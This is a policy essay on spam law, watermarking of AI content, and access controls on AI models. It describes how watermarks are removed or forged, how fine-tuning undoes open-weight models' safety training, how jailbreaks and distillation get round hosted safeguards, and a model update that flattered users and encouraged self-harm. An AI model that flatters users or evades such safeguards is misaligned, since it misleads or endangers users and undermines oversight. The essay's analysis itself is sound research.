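Thirty-six states had passed laws against spam by 2003. About 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, which would have helped people filter advertising, and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware required senders of commercial email to get permission first. Then Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which overrode state laws on commercial email except where they dealt with deception. It banned misleading subject lines and some of the methods spammers used, but otherwise let companies send advertising until the recipient opted out.

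Supporters of the federal law said that email crosses state borders, so having different rules in each state made no sense. Coyne accepts that common rules have benefits but thinks companies tend to call state laws unworkable when those laws become strict or expensive. Congress could have set a strict common rule. It had banned unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991, and the courts upheld the ban partly because such advertising shifts costs to the recipient, as spam also does.

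The law also provided little means of enforcement. The FTC received no extra money or staff for the work, and ordinary recipients could not sue. The technology company MX Logic reported that 97% of spam in 2004 violated the Act.

However, that figure does not show that a stricter rule would have worked. Spammers who ignored a duty to offer an unsubscribe link would presumably have ignored a duty to ask permission. An opt-in rule would mainly have reduced advertising from law-abiding companies, which would still have saved recipients some time unsubscribing. Lawsuits by recipients might have deterred more spammers, but only those who could be identified and reached. Coyne acknowledges that this was hard, because spammers forged their addresses and sent mail through other people's computers. AOL also reported a 10% rise in spam from overseas.

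One proposal did fail because of this problem. Congress had asked the FTC to plan a national Do Not Email registry, modelled on a successful list of people who did not want calls from telemarketers. In June 2004 the FTC (2004) replied that a registry would not reduce spam, might increase it and could not be enforced effectively. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said in Datamation's *Do Not Spam List Great for Spammers* (2004) that spammers would use the registry as a source of valid addresses. In the same report, the agency called for a way to authenticate the origin of email before anyone built a registry. That November the FTC and NIST held a two-day meeting to encourage the development of authentication systems.

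The FTC's advice fits the claim that missing techniques can hold back a policy, but later events fit it less well. Large email providers now routinely check which internet domain a message came from, yet the United States still has no registry. These checks may not be good enough, since a spammer can register a new domain and pass them. But Coyne also found that the movement against spam dispersed after the Act passed, so by the time better techniques arrived, few people were asking Congress to use them.

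Private filters took over much of the work of controlling spam and have made it easier to live with, although it still makes up nearly half of all email, an estimated 160 billion messages a day. The filters may also have made a better law less likely, because people who rarely see spam have little reason to complain about it.

Finn Brunton, a historian of spam, agreed with Coyne in a reply published in Issues in Science and Technology's *Alternative Visions of the Internet*, calling the outcome "a failure of vision and of nerve". Coyne had drawn on his book for her definition of spam, so his agreement is not very independent support for her argument. Her claim that Congress chose a weak law and gave the FTC too little to enforce it is well supported. We don't know how much a stronger law would have reduced spam, partly because the federal Act ended the state experiments that might have shown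 this.

Coyne sees the same pattern in disputes over AI. OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce have warned of a patchwork of state AI laws, and President Trump has made some federal broadband grants depend on states repealing AI laws that his administration considers onerous. In an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *You Have 9,870 Unread Messages*, she said such arguments have some merit but deserve suspicion because they tend to serve technology companies more than users. Her history also gives reason to worry that a weak federal law could end state experiments before anyone has learned which rules work.

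### How far the internet resembles AI

Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) rejects the argument that AI should have light regulation because the internet flourished under it. Governments helped make the internet open. A 1956 antitrust settlement forced AT&T to open its patents, and telephone companies had to carry computer traffic on the same terms as other traffic. Brookings concludes that governments should protect competition in AI before a few companies control the chips, cloud services and models that everyone else needs.

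Others think the internet and AI differ too much for the internet's history to be a reliable guide. Kim attributes the internet's public funding and AI's private development to timing. Private investors held back from the internet until they could see whether it would make money. But they saw the commercial potential of machine learning early, and a few companies already had the data and talent to pursue it.

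In *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, Komaitis (2026) contrasts the early internet, where anyone could publish or build without permission and nobody owned the basic protocols, with the most powerful AI systems, which are closed, expensive and centrally controlled. He puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero", which is far more confident than his evidence allows, since he also describes open models and cooperative projects that give users more control. He still draws lessons from the internet, and recommends that users be able to move between AI systems, inspect them and choose public alternatives.

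These differences make some measures easier to enforce and others harder. An investigator looking for spammers had to trace many people who hid their locations, while a regulator of the most capable AI models would deal with a few well-known companies that depend on costly hardware. But independent researchers would find it harder to repeat what Blaze did. He could study the chip on his own computer, and the NSA let him publish, whereas a researcher who wants to look inside a closed AI model needs the developer's cooperation.

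The encryption dispute is a closer parallel for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once strong encryption was available abroad and as free software, export controls held back American companies more than they kept encryption from people who wanted it. A government that tried to restrict an open-weight model after its release would face much the same problem.

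## Marking AI-generated content

Software can recognise AI-generated content from a signed record attached to the file, a watermark in the content itself, or traces the generator leaves by accident. EU law relies mainly on signed records and watermarks. Signed records are hard to forge but easily lost. Watermarks are more likely to stay with the content, although some designs are easy to forge.

### Signed metadata

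The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a program that follows the standard creates an image, it writes a record of which tool made the image, when, and whether the tool used AI. It adds a hash of the image, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel. It then signs the record with a private key that only the toolmaker should hold.

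A viewer's software checks the image by recomputing the hash and testing the signature against a public key, which a certificate ties to a named company. The check fails if anyone has changed the image or the record. An editing program can add its own signed record, so the file can carry a history of its edits.

The signature proves who made the statement, but the statement may still be false. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record, as does uploading the picture to an app that discards metadata during compression, so a missing record is almost no evidence of whether a picture is genuine. If a program runs entirely on the user's own computer, the private key has to be there too, and the user might extract it and sign whatever they like.

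### Watermarks in images and sound

*WARP* (Abud, Yakushev et al., 2026), a large comparison of image watermarks, distinguishes marks added to a finished image from marks built into the process of generating it. To add a mark to a finished image, developers usually train two neural networks together, one to hide a message in the image and the other to recover it after a simulated distortion such as noise. This teaches the networks to hide the message in a form that survives such distortion.

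Many image generators start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. Developers can add a built-in mark by putting a pattern into the starting noise, which the detector looks for by working backwards from the picture to estimate that noise. Other developers retrain part of the generator so that everything it produces carries the mark. Some marks show only whether they are present, while the largest in the comparison holds 1,024 bits.

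Audio watermarks similarly make changes too slight for listeners to notice. They have to survive different alterations, such as changes in pitch or speed, or re-recording from a speaker.

A watermark is only useful to people who have the right detector. If a company publishes its detector, attackers can use it to check whether they have removed the mark. If the company keeps it private, everyone else depends on the company's checking service. According to IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious image to each AI provider's service.

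### Watermarks in text

In plain text, the mark has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known method in 2023. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking one. (Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the method is the same.) Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding word to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a share *g* being green. It then makes the green words slightly more likely, and the model picks as usual.

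A reader notices nothing, because the green list changes with every word. A detector with the key can reconstruct each list and count the green words. Someone who wrote the text without the key would hit a green word about *g* of the time by chance, so in *n* words the detector expects *gn* green ones. It scores the text by how far the count exceeds that number, measured in standard deviations:

z = (green − *gn*) / √(*ng*(1 − *g*))

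Suppose half the vocabulary is green, so *g* = 0.5, and a 200-word passage contains 130 green words. The number expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. A person would produce a score that high less than once in 50,000 passages.

If 16 words in a 25-word passage are green, the green share is almost the same, but the expected number is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so z = 1.4. More than one in ten human-written passages of that length would score at least as high. To reach 4.2, 23 of the 25 words would have to be green, and a model with so little choice of words would write badly. If about 65% of words are green, the text needs to be roughly 180 words long to score 4.

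Editing weakens the mark in the same way. If someone rewrites half of the 200-word passage, the surviving half would contain about 65 green words and the new half about 50, for a total of 115 and a score of 2.1. About one in fifty human-written passages would score at least that high by chance, so a university that treated this score as proof would wrongly accuse that share of the students who had written their own essays.

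Some long texts are also hard to mark because they leave little choice of words. If a sentence has to name the capital of France, the only correct word is "Paris", whether or not the watermark favours it. Factual or formulaic writing therefore carries a weaker mark than a short story of the same length.

### Detection without a mark

Other detectors look for traces that generators leave unintentionally. Developers usually train these detectors on many examples of real and AI-made content. The detectors don't need cooperation from the company behind the generator, so in principle they could catch content whose maker removed the mark or never added one.

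Their weakness is that they depend on AI-made content being different from human content. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 how much this limits a text detector. They measured performance by the chance that a detector gives a random AI-written passage a higher score than a random human-written one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. If *d* is the statistical distance between AI and human writing, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct, then

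AUC ≤ ½ + *d* − *d*²/2

When the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI-generated text is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUC of at most 0.68. But this distance usually grows with the length of the text, so the limit does not rule out reliable detection of long documents. It also does not apply in the same way to watermarks, which deliberately create a difference that someone with the key can detect.

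The European Commission's code of practice on marking treats such detectors as optional because they "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the law's requirements. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (Santos and Castellanos, 2026) adds that detection works unevenly across languages and faces. An enforcement authority that relied on detection could therefore make more mistakes about some groups of people than others.

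### What survives editing and attack

Abud and colleagues tested 32 image watermarks against 34 kinds of alteration, from compression and cropping to methods designed to erase marks. They used 1,000 images from each of two collections and produced more than 2.8 million altered images. Some watermarks that withstood ordinary distortion were highly vulnerable to being overwritten with another watermark.

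If one company's tool generates a picture and another's edits it, each may embed its own watermark, and the second could damage the first even if no one is trying to deceive. Requiring every company to add a watermark could therefore make some watermarks less reliable. The code of practice addresses part of this problem with a rule that whatever companies add to make their detectors work together must not weaken other watermarks.

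Abud and colleagues calculated the false alarm rates in this comparison by assuming that the bits read from an unmarked image behave like coin tosses. This saves a great deal of testing, but the assumption may not hold for real photographs. An authority that wanted to fine someone would need false alarm rates measured on real photographs.

Newer watermarks can survive fairly strong attempts to remove them. *SERUM* (2026) presents a built-in image watermark and tests it with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked images. The detector found more than 99% of marked images after several milder removal attempts and about 90% after two harsher ones. After the most destructive attempt, it found 58%, far more than detectors for competing designs did. The developers ran these tests themselves, but they did not train the detector on the attacks they used.

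Results for older designs are much worse. *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that removal pushed the AUC below 0.1 for four existing watermarks. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector rated almost all the stripped images as less "marked" than ordinary unmarked ones. An investigator who knew about the attack might be able to use this as evidence of tampering, but a standard detector would report no mark.

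In the same tests, an attacker with a single watermarked image could make unmarked images pass as marked, with an AUC of nearly 1. Such forgery is arguably worse for the public than removal, since a politician could have a mark added to a genuine but damaging photograph and claim it was AI-made. Signed metadata offers some protection, because forging the record requires a company's private key. The paper also proposes a design that resisted both removal and forgery in its tests.

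### What the impossibility proofs show

Some researchers have tried to prove that no watermark can be permanent. *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025) proves that marks in an image's pixels cannot survive an idealised process in which a generative model recreates the image. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved a broader result about text and images. If an attacker can judge whether an altered version is as good as the original, and can keep producing such versions, the attacker can eventually remove any watermark without the secret key and without spoiling the content.

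The assumptions are plausible for someone with good AI tools, and become more so as tools improve. A law that required an unremovable watermark would therefore probably demand the impossible. But the proofs do not show that removal takes few resources, or that a real attacker's result would look as good as the idealised attacker's. They also don't apply to the many people who share AI-made pictures without trying to hide their origin.

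How much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. Marks that survive ordinary sharing could help a platform label most AI-made holiday pictures and advertisements, or a developer keep AI-made text out of its training data. They are a poor defence against a foreign intelligence service before an election, which has the motive and skill to remove them or can use a model that never adds them.

### The duty on providers

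The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act only required people who used AI to make deepfakes to disclose it. Negotiators later added a requirement that companies providing AI systems mark what those systems produce. The Act's preamble lists ways to do this, including watermarks, metadata and cryptographic proof of origin. Legislators clearly had particular techniques in mind, and it is hard to see how they could have written the requirement without them. But ChatGPT and image generators became popular during the same negotiations, which gave legislators a new reason to act. The order of events cannot show how much the techniques and the popularity of these products each contributed.

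A 2026 change to the Act offers a better test. The EU postponed many of the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mondaq (2026). It delayed the marking rules by only four months, and only for systems already on the market. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, legislators blamed the postponement partly on delays in preparing standards that provide "technical solutions" for high-risk systems.

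This fits the argument that rules go ahead when companies have a way to comply. However, the high-risk rules are much broader and probably cost companies more, and legislators also blamed national governments for being slow to set up the necessary bodies. Watermarking had no common standard either, but the marking duty went ahead with a voluntary code instead.

The code's requirements depend on what each technique can do. For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, companies must use both signed metadata and a watermark, because neither meets all the law's requirements alone. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark, because current methods cannot mark it with even basic reliability. The code's drafters expect this threshold to fall as methods improve, so research could extend the duty to shorter text without a change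 to the Act.

Companies must also let people check for the marks, usually for free. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run, but it may never charge regulators, journalists or independent researchers. Companies may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, since a misleading result could do more harm if the person using it does not understand it. By 2 February 2027, companies must make it possible to find the right detector without trying every company's.

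The code's main weakness is that it sets no maximum error rate. Companies have to demonstrate "low error rates" and test against both ordinary editing and attacks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can use their own, which authorities may review. A company could therefore choose tests that its watermark passes. Comparisons like *WARP* could help, because a regulator could require every company to run the same tests.

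The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 had signed the section on marking and detection, and the rest had signed only the one on visible labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the marking section. The image company Midjourney, Grok's developer SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had not, though they may still comply with the law in other ways.

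### What the EU left out

Santos and Castellanos welcome much of the code but identify two main gaps. Companies have to mark content as AI-made, but they do not have to record which system made it, when, or what the AI changed. The code also cannot ensure that marks survive once a developer releases an open-weight model.

Only the open-weight gap is mainly technical. A watermark added as a separate step protects little if users control the software and can skip that step. A watermark built into the model itself is harder to remove, but retraining the model may still remove it. The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) apply the duty to mark content to open-source systems, but not to models released as components for others to build on. The Commission only encourages developers of those models to build in marking. If researchers found a watermark that reliably survived retraining, legislators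 would have a stronger case for requiring it.

The detail about origin is missing for a different reason, since signed metadata can already hold it. The code recommends recording the names of the AI system and the company, and the time of creation, but making this mandatory would have been a choice about burdens and privacy. In its submission on the draft code, WITNESS (2026), the human rights group behind the deepfake response team that Santos and Castellanos describe, asked for both stronger rules on provenance and stronger privacy protection. These demands can conflict, because a detailed history of a video could help a court or help a government find the person who filmed it.

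Platforms have even fewer obligations. They are only encouraged to preserve the marks that companies must embed in their AI tools' output, and to help people detect them. A person who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons and posts it on social media does not have to label it. So viewers might see no label even if everyone involved obeys the AI Act. Santos and Castellanos consider the exemption for personal use the most consequential, because many harmful deepfakes come from private individuals.

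Google objects that the rules could lead to "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" that make it harder for people to get clear context (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). The concern is reasonable, but Massin gave no evidence that this is happening. It also applies more to the visible labels that professional users must put on deepfakes and some published text than to the marks, which people cannot see. The code offers a common EU icon for those labels.

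Google also has a commercial interest in how the marking rules develop. It owns the watermark SynthID and says it is working with companies including Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI to promote industry-wide adoption of interoperable watermarking tools based on SynthID. If enough companies used the same watermark, fact-checkers would have fewer detectors to try. But a method for removing or forging that watermark would affect many companies at once, and Google would have considerable influence over what counts as the state of the art.

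Even a perfect label would do little about some harms, such as the harm to a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual video. The EU responded to this problem by banning AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The ban still depends on what is technically possible, because a general-purpose image generator can stay on the market if its developer has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent such images, and the regulation judges those measures partly by the state of the art.

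### Labelling laws elsewhere

China and California require more of platforms. Since September 2025, Chinese rules have required AI services to put visible labels on content that could mislead people and to embed hidden labels in its metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and tell users whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. This gives platforms some way to deal with content that has lost its metadata, although the "suspected" category depends on an unreliable kind of detection.

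California's AI Transparency Act resembles the EU's approach. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and offer a free detector. The law does not cover text, which avoids the hardest technical problem. From January 2027, a 2025 amendment also requires large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in uploads. The amendment forbids platforms from knowingly removing that data, to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible.

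India relies mainly on users and platforms to label AI-generated content. Business Standard reports that users must disclose such content and platforms must enforce the labelling rules. These rules cover content from generators that add no marks, including open-weight models, but people who want to deceive others are unlikely to disclose their use of AI. Legislators in all these places had access to much the same techniques, so the differences between their laws reflect choices about who should bear the burden.

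### Whether labels reach viewers and change their minds

Platforms publish little evidence of how well they label AI-made content. TikTok says it has tagged more than 3 billion AI videos (Hamit, 2026), which shows that labelling is possible on a large scale. But nobody can tell what share TikTok missed without knowing how many AI videos people uploaded. Indicator's audit is more informative because the reporter knew every item was AI-made and could count the ones platforms failed to label.

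The audit took place before the EU's rules applied, so it cannot show whether they have helped. Repeating it in 2027 would be a cheap way to test this. If generators embedded better marks but platforms still failed to show labels, the main obstacle would be the platforms' choices.

Experiments suggest that labelling content as AI-generated does not always work as legislators would hope, because it can make people doubt accurate information as well as fakes. In 2024 Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

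Labels may also fail to make AI-written arguments less persuasive. In a 2025 study, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and telling people that an AI had written them made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed the label. This is not necessarily a failure, since AI authorship doesn't make a good argument worse, but it gives reason to doubt that labels will protect voters from mass-produced persuasion. Both studies used text, and people may respond differently to a realistic video.

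A platform that labels only some AI-made videos could also make the rest more convincing, if AI labels have a similar effect to fact-checkers' warnings. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried these warnings, people were more likely to believe false headlines without them.

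## Controlling who can use a model

Developers and governments use access controls to limit who can use a model and for what. These controls guard against misuse that labels on AI-made content can't stop, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restricted some of their strongest cybersecurity capabilities to vetted users, because a model that helps defenders find and repair software flaws can also help attackers find them.

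### From internal use to open weights

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, offer it to vetted users, host it for the public, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The more widely it shares the model, the less it can do if something goes wrong:

| Access | What a rule could require | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Protection against theft, tests before staff use the model, reports to a regulator | Change the model or shut it down |
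| Vetted users | Published criteria, identity checks, records of use | Change or withdraw the model, or remove a user |
| Hosted for the public | Refusal of dangerous requests, monitoring, suspension of abusive accounts | Tighten refusals, ban accounts or withdraw the model |
| Downloadable weights | Filtered training data, tests of modified versions, a limited trial before release | Publish a safer version, while old copies keep working |

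One model can be released at two of these levels at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetted organisations get Mythos, while the public gets Fable, which blocks or limits help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

The first three levels also depend on nobody stealing the weights. A thief could use them as freely as if the developer had published them.

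### What hosting makes possible

When a company hosts a model, users send their requests to its computers and the weights stay there. The company can read each request, connect it to an account and refuse it. Google, for example, disables the accounts of people who misuse its Gemini models.

Hosting also lets a company undo a release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Users of open weights can also switch off any filter that comes with the model, and the developer has no record of what they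 ask it.

The US government tested how a recall works on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had announced the first public Fable model three days earlier. It had no way to check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it disabled both models for everyone. As in the Yahoo case, an order about some users was hard to apply only to them without a way to identify them.

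Around 100 American organisations regained access to Mythos first, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with officials.

It is much less clear that the recall was justified. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no details of the security concern, and that the company had seen only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic lost business because of the order, so it has an interest in this account. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to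 consider whether they need controls based on nationality. Such controls would make a future order less disruptive, which might also make the government more willing to issue one.

Hosting also has limits. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently prevent every "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards. Users can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Throughout 2025, Google blocked such attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

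### How companies vet users

Restricted release became prominent in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more. Security teams now apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October:

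| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

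Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and attest to their security practices. For Red Team Access, a firm that tests other companies' security also needs outside proof of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers, and can document its services and a recent job. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier.

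OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply only for the lower of its two tiers, and must pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations can apply for the higher tier, but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access. OpenAI's criteria include how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

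Google launched its Fairwind Program, which gives defenders early access to models, in September 2026 with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) says early access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to secure their systems before attackers can use the same capabilities. Google gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, and only internal security teams may use the models.

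Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon only briefly. It announced the model on 28 October and gave it first to a selected group of security specialists, with Fairwind partners to follow, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that Google was still evaluating the model's safeguards. About two weeks later, Google opened Carbon to developers and to subscribers who pay $100 a month, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*.

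Vetting can verify who applicants are more reliably than it can predict what they will do, and it does not stop people who never apply. Within weeks of Mythos Preview's launch, a group of outsiders was using it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

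### What vetted users have found

In about a month, Anthropic and its partners in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as a weaker Claude model had found in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of the most serious findings and confirmed 90.6% of them.

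Repairs have been much slower. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. By November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, the ledger contained 5,276 findings and marked only 217 as fixed. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

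VulnCheck's count leaves out much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners find and quietly repair in their own software, and Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total. The purpose of the project was for defenders to repair flaws before attackers could learn of them and exploit them. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which VulnCheck considers unimpressive, but a low number is what one would expect if the project worked.

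All these figures measure what defenders gained from access. The number of attacks Anthropic prevented by denying access to everyone else is unknown and would be very hard to estimate. Serious flaws in open-source software took an average of two weeks to patch, about as long as defenders had Carbon before the public did, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. These slow repairs suggest that a head start helps defenders less than the number of discoveries alone would indicate.

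### Making open-weight models harder to misuse

Governments might have more options for open-weight models if the models resisted harmful changes. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material. Anyone with the weights can reverse this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own examples. Casper and colleagues report that within dozens of steps, or adjustments of the weights, such attacks consistently defeat both standard safety training and attempts to make a model "unlearn" a subject. Researchers often report that their sturdier defences withstand thousands of examples, but the best lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

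In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring knowledge relevant to biological weapons in the first place. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and filtered it for the others to remove that knowledge.

The filter first searched for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". About 8% of the documents in the main training set contained at least two, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of these documents. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

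The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions related to the knowledge needed for a weapon. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, which quickly undid a leading alternative defence, did not restore the missing knowledge.

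These results are encouraging, but the defence has a serious gap. A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one, so a model with a search tool might find what its developer had left out. Adding the alternative defence largely fixed this, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

The attack's ten thousand steps also took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data may be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much harder.

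It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found it ineffective in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to explain why the results differ. Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of science. Its value against hacking is uncertain because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. This is a problem for policy because hacking is the main reason companies now restrict their models.

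Different research teams also use different attacks and measurements, which makes their defences hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and reports the results of nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models. A regulator could already require developers to run similar tests before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful purposes before publishing it. But requiring that open-weight models be impossible to modify for harm would amount to banning them, since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

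A developer could also release a model in stages, watching how a small group uses it before publishing the weights. At an intermediate stage, users could run most of the model while the developer keeps a few layers on its own server. This slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts of small models. It is unknown whether they could do so for the largest models. The developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far smaller than those O'Brien and colleagues trained.

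### How much time restrictions buy

Restricting a hosted model helps only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the leading models by 6 to 12 months. If that gap applied to hacking, a model with abilities like those of Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download sometime between October 2026 and April 2027. The estimates concern general ability, so the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter.

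Using a model with a given level of ability also gets cheaper over time. If the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 13-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Training costs may not fall as fast, so a criminal group may still have to wait for someone else to publish a capable model. Once someone does, the cost of using it will not hold the group back for long.

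Delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time to repair the systems attackers would target. Governments could try to extend the delay by persuading open-weight developers to withhold dangerous models, or by checking who buys large amounts of computing power. Both would probably require agreement between countries, and better safeguards on one company's service cannot replace that agreement.

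### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, as well as the Linux Foundation. Anthropic could reasonably answer that billions of people depend on these companies' software, so repairing it first protects the most people. But this is a better reason for giving large companies early access than for giving them an advantage over smaller rivals. A security start-up less than a year old may struggle to qualify for Red Team Access, and OpenAI does not let ordinary Daybreak users build the service into products for customers.

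Independent researchers generally have access only to the lower tiers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's programme had rejected them even though they had passed the identity check and Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. One complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a rejection or explain the checks behind it, and the company has apologised for removing people's access after a fault in its own verification process.

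Researchers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Special access for auditors could make some of this research possible without open weights, but probably not the experiments that no company would think to approve.

People in poorer countries may find it even harder to get access. Daybreak is not available in every region, and Glasswing's June expansion covered organisations in just over fifteen countries. Certified testers and background checks are also harder to provide in countries with little security industry. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. This helps with shared software, because a repair to Linux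 benefits users everywhere, but it does much less for a government whose tax system runs on software that nobody with access to the model will examine.

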